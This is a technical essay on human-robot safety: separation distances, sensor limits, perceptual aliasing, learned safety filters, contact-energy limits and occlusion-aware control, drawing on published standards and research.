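ISO/TS 15066 lets designers use the person's measured speed, or 1.6 m/s if the system does not measure it. Walter, Bexten and colleagues (2022), in *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing*, assume 2 m/s instead, which would raise the distance in the example to 1.35 m. They add that a person's arm can move even faster, though only within its reach, and that the method cannot stop people from walking into a stationary robot.

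#### Slower and coarser sensing

Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 m to the required separation, because the person and the robot both keep moving at full speed. According to its data sheet, the small scanner has a response time of 80 ms and can be set to require between 2 and 16 successive scans to confirm an object, which helps filter out dust. If the 80 ms covers two scans, sixteen would take 0.64 s, and the extra time would add almost 1.5 m.

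Coarser resolution increases C. IEC's camera specification sets C at 208 mm for a device that detects objects of 40 mm, close to the value in the example. At 55 mm, C is 388 mm. Above 55 mm, C rises to 850 mm, the standard reach of an arm, because such a device might not respond until the person's body enters the zone. If the device responds only once the test piece is completely inside the zone, IEC also adds the size of the test piece.

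The next table changes the example step by step. The last two rows assume that the robot brakes equally hard at every speed.

| Change to the example | Separation distance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.19 m |
| Reaction time of 0.3 s | 1.71 m |
| C of 0.85 m | 1.84 m |
| Both of these | 2.36 m |
| Robot speed of 0.25 m/s | 0.61 m |
| Robot speed of 2 m/s | 2.22 m |

Some published distances are much smaller. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey, gives 0.236 m for a UR10e arm moving at 5 m/s. The calculation leaves out C and the uncertainty in the person's position, and allows 4 ms for the robot's reaction and 0.1 s and 5 cm for stopping. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 s travels 25 cm, not 5 cm, and the 4 ms covers only the robot's own control loop. A scanner that takes 80 ms to respond would add 0.53 m.

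#### Robots without a fixed path

When a robot runs a fixed program, engineers can calculate beforehand the space the arm might sweep through while braking from any point on its path, and place light curtains around that space. For motion that software generates as the robot works, Walter and colleagues propose recalculating the space continuously. Their method covers the case where the motors lose control and the brakes alone stop the arm. It requires a controller that plans the path ahead and monitors whether the arm follows it.

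*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* (Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitoring system loaded with a copy of the robot's program, so that it could calculate the arm's future positions instead of extrapolating them. Neither calculation nor extrapolation transfers easily to a learned policy, because the policy's next motion depends on observations it has not yet received. The designer can assume that the arm may move at its top speed in any direction, or add a separately graded speed limit and calculate S from that limit.

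People can approach a robot with a mobile base from any side, so their direction of approach is also unknown. According to ISO's list of changes, the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, includes a separation distance for this case.

### What the false stops cost

Podgorelec and colleagues call an operator, an animal or any other moving obstacle an "intruder", and their system slows the robot for all of them. This is the simplest form of the rule, and it requires a lot of clear floor space in a busy stockroom. An arm that reaches 0.8 m from its base, with a separation distance of 1.2 m, needs a clear circle with a radius of 2 m, or more than 12 m² of floor. Raising C to 0.85 m increases that to about 22 m².

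A cart that crosses the smaller circle at 1 m/s keeps the arm stopped for about 4 seconds. The small scanner waits at least another 2 seconds before an automatic restart, so 60 carts an hour would stop the arm for about 6 minutes, a tenth of its working time. Other robots cause the same stops. If somebody leaves a carton on the floor inside the circle, the arm stays stopped until somebody moves it.

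Designers can use more than one zone so that the robot slows down in some cases where it would otherwise stop, though it still cannot tell a cart from a worker. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the usual arrangement of a green zone for full speed, a yellow one for reduced speed and a red one for stopping.

Large distances also prevent people and robots from working side by side. Walter and colleagues studied robots that fasten collars onto aircraft fuselages while a worker follows behind to finish the places the robot cannot reach. The farther back the worker has to stay, the less the two can do at once, and the more likely the worker is to stop the robot by accident.

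The rule cannot apply to everything, because a robot that stays 1.2 m away from every unidentified object can never pick one up. The designer has to exempt the goods on the shelf, the item in the gripper and the arm itself. One solution is to let the robot come close only at a speed that meets the contact limits. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) combines the two methods this way. In its demonstration, the robot slowed when the person came within 1.58 m and stopped when their head came within 0.85 m.

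That system measured distances between points on the person's body and points on the robot, which restricts the robot less than a fixed zone does. But it had to locate the body parts first, and the researchers warn that an obstructed view could make it misjudge where they are.

### Telling people from machines

Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, tried to recover the time robots lose when vehicles pass. A driverless cart has known dimensions and a planned route, so they argued that the robot need not allow for it approaching as a person might. They multiplied S_h, the part of the required separation distance that covers a person's approach, by 1 for a person and 0 for a machine.

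They calculated the effect of removing S_h for a KUKA arm moving at 2.5 m/s, leaving out C and the position errors. For a person walking at 1.6 m/s, they give the original separation distance as 2.92 m in one place and 3.5 m in another. They report that removing S_h shortens it to about 1.5 m, a reduction of more than 50%.

Their figures imply that the robot needs half a second to react and another half second to stop. But they also assume it travels only 7 cm while braking, and an arm that slows evenly from 2.5 m/s over 7 cm stops in about 0.06 s. With that stopping time, the distance would fall from 2.2 to 1.3 m, a saving of 40%. Either way, the saving is in distance, and they did not measure how much working time a robot would gain. They do cite an experiment by Scalera and colleagues in which zones that changed size with the speeds of the robot and operator made a sorting task 10% quicker.

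Himmelsbach and colleagues used two small thermal cameras to tell people from machines. Both had 32 × 32 pixels, with fields of view of 33 and 90 degrees. If the hottest pixel exceeded 24 °C, the software classified the scene as containing a person. In a room at about 22 °C, they took 100 readings of one operator, 183 cm tall, at each of eight distances from 0.5 to 4 m. The narrow camera's readings were at least 5 °C higher than for the empty scene at every distance, but the wide camera's were much like those for the empty scene from 2.5 m onwards.

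The researchers consider that a cart with a hot motor might count as a person, and rightly conclude that this wastes time but does not endanger anyone. The opposite error is dangerous because the wide camera could classify an approaching person as a machine at 2.5 m, and the robot would carry on at full speed. By the time the camera recognised them at 2 m, they would be 0.9 m too close for the robot to stop in time.

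A scanner treats every object as a person, but this method treats every object as a machine unless it appears warm. The researchers' images show that clothing lowers the measured temperature and glasses block the radiation. Someone in a hooded coat with their back to the camera may therefore lose the protection an ordinary scanner would give. In a warm room, everything exceeds the 24 °C threshold, so the false stops return. Raising the threshold to prevent them makes the method more likely to miss a person.

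Himmelsbach and colleagues also suggest replacing the factor of 0 or 1 with the probability that the object is a person. This seems wrong for a safety distance, because at a probability of 50% the robot allows for only half the distance that a person, if present, will walk toward it.

A safer rule would exempt only objects that signal that they are machines. The researchers mention carts that transmit their position by radio or carry a QR code. Anything without a valid signal or code would still count as a person, so a broken transmitter would cause a false stop. They rule out weight as a criterion because the load on a cart's wheel can be the same as the load on a worker's foot.

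Any of these methods would itself be a safety function. A laptop running Matlab processed the thermal cameras' output, which is fine for a proof of concept but far below performance level d.

### People the distance rule misses

A scanner that sweeps a plane 30 cm above the floor can detect a standing person's legs, but it would miss someone lying down, because IEC takes a body to be 20 cm thick. Lowering the plane to 15 cm would catch the torso but might miss an outstretched arm or leg. A scanner that monitors a volume can do better, although its zone has to end slightly above the floor, or detecting the floor would stop the robot.

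**Reaching over.** A worker can lean across a low scanned plane and put a hand near the robot arm while their feet are still outside the zone. The 0.2 m allowed for C in the example is far too little to cover this. IEC's camera specification recommends that the top of the sensed zone be at least 2.4 m high for fine resolutions and 1.4 m for coarse ones. Coarse devices need less height because their separation distance already includes the full reach of a person's arm. Controls, Drives & Automation reports that ISO 13855 now determines C from the cases of reaching over, through and under the sensed zone.

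A scanner will normally detect a forklift, but the formula for separation distance is based on walking speed. At 3 m/s, a forklift driver covers 1.2 m in the time the example robot needs to stop, compared with 0.64 m for a pedestrian, so the separation distance should be 1.75 m. The scanner is tested only up to 1.6 m/s unless the manufacturer claims a higher speed. If the robot exempts vehicles because they are machines, the driver loses even the protection calculated for a pedestrian. The same applies to somebody who hitches a ride on a driverless cart.

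Every practical version of the rule exempts expected objects, such as the shelves on a mobile robot's map, and the robot can miss a person behind or inside one. A person behind a shelf is hidden until they step out, possibly well within the separation distance. Someone crouching against the shelf may be hard to distinguish from its outline. The rule protects a worker under a heap of plastic sheeting in the stockroom only while the heap is missing from the map. After a few days of false stops, someone will probably add the heap to the map, and the robot will then treat anyone under it as part of the heap.

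## When a person and an object look the same to the robot

Once someone has added the heap of plastic sheeting to the stockroom robot's map, the distance rule no longer keeps the arm away from it. The learned policy then has to deal with the heap using camera images, which show only sheeting whether or not a worker is underneath. A larger network or more training data may seem the obvious remedy, but neither can help, for the following reason:

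1. A controller's action depends only on its observations.
2. Two scenes can produce the same observations although only one of them contains a person.
3. The controller therefore acts the same way in both scenes.
4. Either it takes an action that endangers the person, or it gives up that action in the scene where it was harmless.

The exception is an action that is acceptable in both scenes, such as moving so slowly that a collision would not injure anyone.

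Let g be the function that maps a state s to the robot's observation, o = g(s). If g(s₁) = g(s₂), then π(g(s₁)) = π(g(s₂)) for any policy π. Training changes π but not g. It can turn a robot that crosses every heap into one that crosses none, but it cannot produce one that crosses only the empty heaps.

The first premise holds for hand-written controllers as well as learned ones, because a controller has no other input. Whether the second holds depends on the sensors and the place. Real images never match exactly because they contain noise, but if the noise has the same distribution with and without a worker, the robot still takes each action equally often in both scenes. If the worker makes a slight bulge in the sheeting, the images differ in more than noise, and a trained network may detect the difference.

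Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, named this problem perceptual aliasing and showed that it destabilises algorithms that learn by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that can only look forward and should back up only if a battery charger is behind it.

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a version of this problem with a robot arm that tilted an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice. A safety filter had to prevent spills, using a network that predicts the outcome of a movement from camera images. When the bottle was full, the network rated a spill as unlikely for more than half of the movements that caused one.

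Kim and colleagues then made the filter stricter, aiming to let through only about 12% of spills. In 50 trials with each kind of bottle, the filter stopped the pour in 86% of trials with a full bottle and 82% of trials with an empty one. The stricter filter missed fewer spills but caused more needless stops. When the network also received data from a touch sensor on the gripper, the filter still stopped the pour in 86% of trials with a full bottle, but in only 40% of trials with an empty one.

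### One heap in a thousand

Suppose that 1 heap in 1,000 hides a worker. An arm that crosses every heap at 1 m/s hits one worker per 1,000 heaps. If it crosses one heap an hour, it hits a worker every six weeks of continuous operation. An arm that never crosses a heap hits nobody, but it gives up the 999 crossings in every 1,000 that would have been harmless.

The arm could also cross every heap at 0.07 m/s, the contact limit for a trapped face. Each crossing would then take about 13 seconds longer, adding about 3.7 hours per 1,000 heaps. The arm would still touch the worker and have to detect the contact and let go, but the touch should be tolerable. There may be no acceptable contact speed if the arm is carrying a box cutter or the robot's wheels would roll over the heap.

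Adding a thermal sensor that finds 95% of workers and raises a false alarm at 2% of empty heaps reduces missed workers from 1 in 1,000 heaps to 1 in 20,000. Out of 20,000 heaps, 20 hide a worker, and the sensor finds 19 of them. It also raises about 400 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 22 is real. The table compares the options over 20,000 heaps.

| What the robot does | Workers hit at 1 m/s | Empty heaps it refuses to cross | Extra crossing time |
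|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses every heap at 1 m/s | 20 | 0 | None |
| Never crosses | 0 | 19,980 | None |
| Crosses every heap at 0.07 m/s | 0 | 0 | 74 hours |
| Stops at a thermal alarm, otherwise crosses at 1 m/s | 1 | 400 | None |
| Slows to 0.07 m/s at a thermal alarm, otherwise crosses at 1 m/s | 1 | 0 | 1.5 hours |

Slowing down at alarms looks like the best compromise, but at one heap an hour, the robot still hits a worker at full speed about once every 2.3 years. For comparison, performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure in 114 years, though it covers only faults.

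For the worker the thermal sensor misses, the robot receives an image of sheeting and no alarm, just as it does for 19,580 empty heaps. The argument therefore applies again to this group. The calculation also treats misses as random. If the sensor misses everyone in a thick coat, it gives no protection to a worker who always wears one.

The scoring used in training determines which of these options the robot learns to choose. Suppose a harmless crossing earns 1 point and hitting a worker loses H points. Without the thermal sensor, crossing at full speed earns a positive score on average as long as H is below 999. If the only alternative is to stop, a well-trained policy will cross every heap when the penalty is 500 and none when it is 2,000. With the thermal sensor, crossing when there is no alarm earns a positive average score up to a penalty of 19,580. The rule "do not injure a person"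 doesn't specify how many harmless crossings would offset an injury.

### The best that any policy can do with a given sensor

Most sensors give some information about most hazards, unlike the camera, which gives none about what is under the sheeting. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) derives a limit on how well any policy can perform a task with a given sensor. It measures performance as expected reward, which is the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, over all the situations the robot might meet.

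The limit depends on two quantities. One is the expected reward of the best blind plan, which ignores the sensor. Call it q. The other is the mutual information I between the observation and the true state, which measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty about the state on average. Majumdar and colleagues combine them into the sensor's "task-relevant information potential", τ. In its best-known version, τ is the largest value of p between 0 and 1 for which

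p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

The left side measures how far a reward of p is from the blind plan's reward of q. It is zero when p equals q and grows as p rises above q, so the sensor's information limits how much the robot can improve on the blind plan. The theorem for a single decision is that no policy can have an expected reward above τ.

For example, suppose the best blind plan succeeds half the time and the sensor supplies 0.1 nats of information (about a seventh of a bit). Then no policy can succeed more than 72% of the time. If the sensor supplies no information, no policy can do better than the best blind plan. For tasks with several decisions, a second theorem applies the same limit step by step, backwards from the last decision.

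Majumdar and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated robot that had to get past six randomly placed cylinders by choosing one of ten preset paths. The robot received a reward of 1 if it avoided a collision and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward was the probability of a safe passage. The robot's depth sensor measured distances along a fan of rays, with random errors and an occasional missed obstacle.

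With 5 rays, the limit for any policy was 0.79, however large the network or long the training. A neural network that received 50 rays reached about 0.86. A network with a sensor range of 1.5 m likewise beat the limit for a range of 0.9 m, which is unsurprising because the cylinders stood about a metre ahead. The researchers estimated these limits from random samples, with 95% confidence.

The bound limits expected reward and does not guarantee each person's safety. Suppose the stockroom robot earns 1 each time it crosses an empty heap or stops at an occupied one. Crossing every heap scores an average of 0.999. Stopping at every thermal alarm scores 0.980, because the 400 false stops outnumber the 19 workers spared. A heavy enough penalty for injuries would reverse the order, but the score would still be an average. Because the bound is an upper limit, it can show that a sensor is inadequate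 for a task but cannot show that one is adequate.

In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, Pacelli and Theodorou (2026) point out further weaknesses in the original bound. It requires bounded costs and a finite set of actions, and it calculates the sensor's information as if the robot moved without feedback. A good controller keeps the robot close to where it should be, so the sensor provides less information than the original calculation assumes. Their version corrects for this. In a simple problem with a known optimal cost, the corrected bound was more than 80% of that cost at moderate sensor noise. It still applies only to the expected cost.

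### Four objections

A robot that remembers earlier observations or moves to get new ones may be able to distinguish a person from an object that currently looks the same. Knowing where people usually are, or choosing actions at random, only changes how likely the robot is to harm someone.

#### Memory of earlier frames

The camera may have recorded the worker crawling under the sheeting ten minutes ago. A policy could use this to stop the robot, but only if it stores earlier frames instead of receiving just the current one.

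*Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which success depends on memory. A robot moves towards a wall with two doors, one spanning heights 0 to 1 and the other 2 to 3. It can steer up or down, but it gets only one reading of its height, from a beacon that is off by 1, and it never finds out whether the reading was too high or too low.

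No policy that uses only the current observation can guarantee a safe passage. A policy that stores the beacon's reading and updates it with each movement can steer until the stored value is between 1 and 2. The robot is then level with the lower door if the beacon read too high, and with the upper door if it read too low. The robot still cannot tell which case it is in, but memory lets it find an action that is safe in both.

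Memory therefore helps when the past differed in a way that the sensors recorded. If the worker crawled under the heap before the robot arrived, the robot's whole history of observations is the same as if no one were there. The argument then applies to histories instead of single observations. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2011) includes this requirement in its definition of a strategy, which must choose the same action whenever the sequence of observations is the same.

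#### Moving to get a better view

A change of viewpoint may be all the robot needs to detect a person behind a shelf. If a person is under a heap, the camera might pick up a boot sticking out from the other side. Whitehead and Ballard's system learned where to direct its visual attention as well as how to do its task.

If sheeting completely covers a worker, the robot would have to lift the sheeting or wait for it to move to detect them. Whatever it does to check must be safe if someone is there. Checking also takes time, so training that rewards only speed discourages it. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes a controller that handles information gathering separately from safety and from reaching the goal. Engineers have mathematical certificates for safety and goal reaching, but no straightforward equivalent for information gathering.

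#### Knowing where people usually are

If workers rarely crawl under sheeting at night, the chance that a heap of it hides someone may be 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. That reduces the expected number of injuries a hundredfold, but the robot still cannot tell an occupied heap from an empty one.

Prior knowledge can replace a sensor if it rules out the dangerous case. Majumdar and colleagues describe a robot that must reach a goal without falling into lava, starting from an unknown position. The moves left, right, right reach the goal from every possible start, so the robot does not need to sense its position. Statistics about workers do not rule out a person being present. A locked stockroom door comes much closer to doing so if it has a switch that cuts the robot's power when somebody opens it.

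Some safety filters ignore probabilities for this reason. The one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) keeps track of every state that is still possible given the history, however unlikely. It therefore treats a 1 in 100,000 chance that a worker is under the heap the same as a 1 in 10 chance.

Someone also has to estimate the odds. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 heap in 1,000 hides a worker, they would have to check about 3,000 heaps and find nobody. Even then, the odds might change, because workers who notice that the robot always avoids the heap may become less careful around it.

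#### Randomised actions

A robot that tosses a coin at each heap may cross one and stop at the next, even if the two look identical. But the toss doesn't depend on whether a worker is there, so the robot is equally likely to cross either way. Compared with crossing every heap, crossing half of them halves both the injuries and the harmless crossings.

Randomising can still improve the average reward in some tasks. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, describe an agent that moves between two states it cannot tell apart, each of which calls for a different action. If the agent always takes the same action, it gains at most once, then gets stuck in the state where that action is wrong and loses at every step. If it chooses at random, it breaks even on average. An agent that could distinguish the states would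 gain at every step. One that alternates between the two actions does almost as well, losing at most once, but it has to remember its previous action.

Choosing actions at random might help a robot that keeps trying the same blocked route, but it doesn't help where safety has to be certain, as *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007) explains. If a randomised strategy is certain to be safe, every action it might pick is safe, so a fixed choice among those actions works just as well.

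### Missing from the sensor or lost in the network

A robot may treat two scenes alike even though its sensors registered a difference. Many networks compress the observation o into a latent state, z = E(o), and the policy or safety filter receives only z. The encoder E can map two different observations to the same z, which removes the difference before it reaches the policy or filter.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, demonstrated this with a simulated ball in a maze. They created 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in each pair differed only in the position of a block, so that the same push was safe in one and caused a collision in the other. The block was visible in the camera images. But they had trained the encoder to predict how its latent state would change, without any information about which pushes were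 dangerous, and the latent state contained almost no information about the block.

A safety filter using this latent state made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing both pushes in 484 pairs and accepting both in the other 116. When Mootz and colleagues added labels for safe and unsafe pushes to the encoder's training, the filter distinguished the scenes in only 10% of pairs. With a separate encoder trained only on the labels, it did so in 86%, and it also refused about half as many safe pushes on other test data. All three encoders received the same images, so the information needed to distinguish the scenes was available to each.

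When the encoder has discarded the information, more training can therefore help if it changes the encoder. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove that retraining only the later stages may be useless. In their example, a system has two quantities, x and y, and the encoder keeps only x. The system becomes unsafe as y grows, but y never affects x. The network still predicts x perfectly, so a monitor that looks for prediction errors finds none. No other monitor that receives only the latent states and the commands can detect the failure either.

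If y does affect x, a monitor can work out y from how x changes over time. For example, a worker under the heap may move the sheeting by shifting position.

Training cannot restore information that the sensor never captured, though it may still lead to safer behaviour. In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. The researchers estimated how much an image reveals about whether the wax is too hot, on a scale from 0 to 1. Colour images scored 0.22 and infrared images 0.80.

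They then trained a network that received only colour images to reconstruct the infrared ones as well. Its score was 0.15, so the extra training had not made the colour images more informative. Yet the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, up from 3 of 20. The network had probably learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, which is true at any temperature. The robot often lifted it earlier than necessary because it still could not detect how hot the wax was.

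To find out where a robot loses the information that a person is present, engineers can record raw sensor data from heaps with and without a volunteer underneath, with the arm switched off, and train a new classifier on the full-resolution data. If the classifier can distinguish occupied heaps from empty ones, the sensor captures the information and the robot's software discards it later, possibly when it shrinks the image to 224 pixels. If the classifier fails, a better one might still succeed. Until somebody finds one, the robot needs another sensor or has to treat every heap as occupied.

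## Safety filters that assume the worst a person could do

Treating every heap as occupied is an example of a general method. Wherever the robot cannot rule out a person, engineers make it act as if one were there and about to make the most dangerous move possible. A safety filter allows the learned policy's action only if the robot would stay within its safety limits however the person moved, up to an assumed bound such as a top walking speed. The safety proof covers only the filter, so engineers can retrain the policy without redoing the proof.

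### Checking an action before the robot takes it

An arm moving fast towards someone half a metre away has not touched them yet, but it may already be unable to stop in time. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which the robot cannot avoid breaking one. The filter therefore checks a way of stopping together with each action. It repeats the following loop many times a second:

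1. The policy proposes an action, such as a new target position for the arm.
2. The filter plans the first short step of that motion and appends a fallback, usually braking to a standstill.
3. It computes every place the robot could occupy during the step and the fallback, and every place the person could occupy in the same period.
4. If the two regions do not overlap at any moment, the robot takes the step. If they do, the robot carries out the fallback that the filter approved in the previous cycle.

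If the robot starts at a standstill, which counts as safe, it always has a safe way to stop, however bad the policy's next proposal is, because every step it takes ends where an approved fallback begins.

The regions in step 3 come from reachable sets. A reachable set contains every state a system could reach within a given time. Suppose a tracking system locates a hand to within 2 cm, its readings are 0.05 s old, and the robot needs 0.3 s to finish its step and stop. If the hand moves no faster than 1.6 m/s, it could be anywhere within 1.6 × 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.58 m of the measured position. Exact reachable sets are usually too hard to compute, so the software uses simple shapes that are certain to contain them, such as a cylinder with rounded ends around each forearm. A shape that is too large causes false stops but doesn't endanger anyone.

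The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists what such a filter needs: recent estimates of the situation with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the calculation fails. Braking suits an arm on a fixed base, but a robot that has to balance may fall over if it stops.

#### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how quickly the robot may approach danger. The designer chooses a quantity h that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in a violation. The filter then allows only commands for which

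ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all.

Suppose h is the clearance to a wall in metres and α is 0.75 per second. The robot may then approach the wall at up to 0.75 m/s from 1 m away, but at only 0.15 m/s from 20 cm. It may move parallel to the wall at any speed. If the policy's command violates the inequality, the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

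The inequality may require more braking than the robot can manage. In this example, a robot approaching at 2 m/s would have to decelerate at 1.5 m/s², but a heavily loaded one might achieve only 1 m/s². Backup control barrier functions deal with this by simulating the fallback manoeuvre from the loop above and keeping the robot in states from which the manoeuvre succeeds.

### A filter that allows gentle contact

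Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has developed the loop for robot arms near people. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) applied it to a policy that learned by trial and error. The policy chose a target for the arm five times a second, and the filter checked the motion 250 times a second. The arm had to stop completely before anyone could reach it, on the assumption that no part of a person moves faster than 2 m/s.

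They tested the filter in simulation, using a motion recording of someone who walks up to a table and works with a wrench. Without the filter, the moving arm hit the person in about 20% of attempts to reach random targets. With it, the arm never hit the person while moving, although in about 10% of attempts the recorded person walked into the stationary arm. The arm reached about 65% of its targets with or without the filter.

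In a second task, the person blocked the shortest path. The policy trained without the filter never learned to go round the person, but the one trained with the filter did. Collisions ended an attempt early, so the filter gave the policy more chance to explore. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, left their energy filter off during training so that the policy would learn from its mistakes.

An arm that stops whenever someone is within reach is idle much of the time. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the arm touch people as long as its kinetic energy stays below a limit for the body part and the type of contact.

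#### Telling free contact from clamping

A hand that can move away tolerates a much harder knock from a sharp tool than a hand pressed against a table. The filter classes a possible contact as free unless all of the following hold:

- The person's body part could touch both the robot and a fixed surface, or two segments of the robot.
- The gap between them could shrink to the thickness of the body part or less. The filter uses the 95th percentile of adult measurements for this.
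- Some part of the robot segment is moving towards the surface.

If two hands could be on top of each other, the filter adds their thicknesses. The test uses reachable sets, so it covers every position the hand could get to in time.

The energy limits for a blunt part and for a sharp edge are as follows.

| Body part | Blunt, free or clamped | Sharp edge, free | Sharp edge, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
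| Hand | 0.49 J | 0.375 J | 0.02 J |
| Lower arm | 1.3 J | 0.375 J | 0.02 J |
| Upper arm | 1.5 J | 0.2 J | 0.02 J |
| Chest | 1.6 J | 0.2 J | 0.02 J |
| Face | 0.11 J | 0.11 J | 0.02 J |

If an arm has an effective mass of 4.3 kg, as in one test, the speed limit for a sharp edge hitting a hand is about 0.42 m/s if the hand is free to move, but only 0.10 m/s if it is clamped.

These limits use two definitions of harm. The limits for blunt shapes come from ISO's values, which are based on the onset of pain, while those for sharp shapes come from experiments on skin damage. As a result, the limits allow a wedge-shaped tool to hit a free hand with 2 J, four times the energy they allow for a blunt one. Thumm and colleagues also assume that human skin resembles the animal dew claws used in those experiments.

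#### Results and assumptions

Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated a robot arm working in the same space. They measured how much of its path the arm covered, as a percentage of what an arm with no safety limits covered. The arm covered 7% with a fixed stopping zone of radius 1.17 m, 39% with a speed cap of 0.25 m/s, and 59% when it stopped at the last possible moment, much as in the 2022 version. With the new filter it covered 93%, or 82% if the filter treated every contact as clamping. The drop to 82% is puzzling for blunt tools, because the limits for blunt contact are the same with or without clamping.

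On a real arm, the new filter achieved 94%, compared with 56% for stopping at the last moment. The researchers also drove the arm into a force-measuring device, with five trials for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and no force exceeded its limit. In free collisions with a pendulum, the energy transferred also stayed within limits.

Thumm and colleagues' guarantee assumes that a sensor measures the person's posture with bounded error and delay. They used a motion-tracking system for this. If the sensor fails to detect someone, the error has no bound and the proof does not apply. In the force tests, they entered the body part's position by hand, so the results support the energy calculation but do not show that the system can detect people.

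These filters also assume that nobody moves into the arm hard enough to make the impact worse. The filter allows for a hand moving at 1.6 m/s when it computes where the hand could be, but not when it computes the energy of the collision. If a hand at that speed hits an arm moving toward it at 0.4 m/s, the relative speed is 2.0 m/s and the collision has 25 times the energy it would have if the hand were still.

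### A person just beyond every visible edge

The filter does not need a measured position if the designer assumes that a person may be anywhere the robot cannot see. For a robot driving towards the end of a shelf, the worst case is someone just behind the shelf's end who steps out straight at the robot, because anyone farther back would take longer to reach it. *Occlusion-Aware Consistent Model Predictive Control for Robot Navigation in Occluded Obstacle-Dense Environments* (2025) likewise treats obstacles at the edge of a hidden region as typically the greatest threat.

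Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved with theorem-proving software how much distance the robot needs. If it holds its speed v until it reacts, the distance d to the nearest possible person must satisfy

d > v²/2b + Vv/b + ε(v + V)

where b is the robot's braking deceleration, V is the person's top speed and ε is the reaction time. This matches the separation distance in ISO/TS 15066 without its allowances for intrusion and measurement errors.

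With a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 s and braking at 3 m/s², a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 0.17 + 0.53 + 0.26 = 0.96 m. At 0.5 m/s, it needs 0.04 + 0.27 + 0.21 = 0.52 m. The table gives the highest permitted speed for several distances. Its last column sets aside 0.3 m for an outstretched hand and measurement errors, as in the earlier separation-distance example.

| Distance to the visible edge | Highest speed | Highest speed with 0.3 m set aside |
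|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.9 m/s | 1.7 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 0.14 m/s | 0 |

Within 16 cm of the edge, the robot is not allowed to move, even without the extra margin, because the person could cover that distance before the robot reacts. A robot that stays close to the shelf will therefore get stuck at the corner. Taking the corner wide keeps the robot farther from the edge and lets it see around the corner sooner.

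A person running at 3 m/s exceeds the assumed walking speed. To allow for them, the robot would have to slow to about 0.6 m/s at 1 m from the edge.

#### The meaning of "safe" in the proof

Mitsch and colleagues proved what they call passive safety, which means that the robot is always stationary by the time anyone touches it. *Methods for Collision-Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2014) points out that in some situations nothing stronger can be proved, and avoiding a collision then depends on what the obstacle does. A robot that stops in front of somebody carrying a tall box satisfies passive safety, but the person may still walk into the robot and fall.

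A stricter version, passive friendly safety, also requires the robot to leave the other party enough room to stop. If a person takes 0.5 s to react and then slows down at 2 m/s², the robot has to leave another 1.44 m. The robot then could not move at all within 1.6 m of a blind corner. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a weaker version for robots with incomplete sensor coverage. In that version, the robot is responsible only for collisions within the area it monitors, so a person who approaches from an unmonitored area behind it would have to avoid the collision themselves.

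#### Many hidden places at once

*OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to robots surrounded by hidden regions. The method outlines each region the robot cannot see into and expands it at the top speed of whatever might be inside. A backup control barrier function then keeps the robot in states from which a fallback manoeuvre would avoid all the expanding regions.

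They tested two simulated robots in a 30 m square with up to 30 or 50 moving discs, which could hide one another from the robots. At the highest densities, the robots completed their routes in 86% and 70% of 100 trials, more often than with any of the five other methods tested. The remaining trials ended when the robot collided or the filter found no permitted command. The proof holds only if a safe fallback exists after every new observation, so it does not rule out these failures. If a disc passes close by and suddenly hides an area next to the robot, there may be no safe fallback.

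Kim, Park and colleagues also ran a test without human participants, in which a real wheeled robot drove past a wall that hid a second robot. With a filter that considered only visible obstacles, the first robot reacted too late and collided. With the new filter, it steered away from the hidden area before the second robot appeared.

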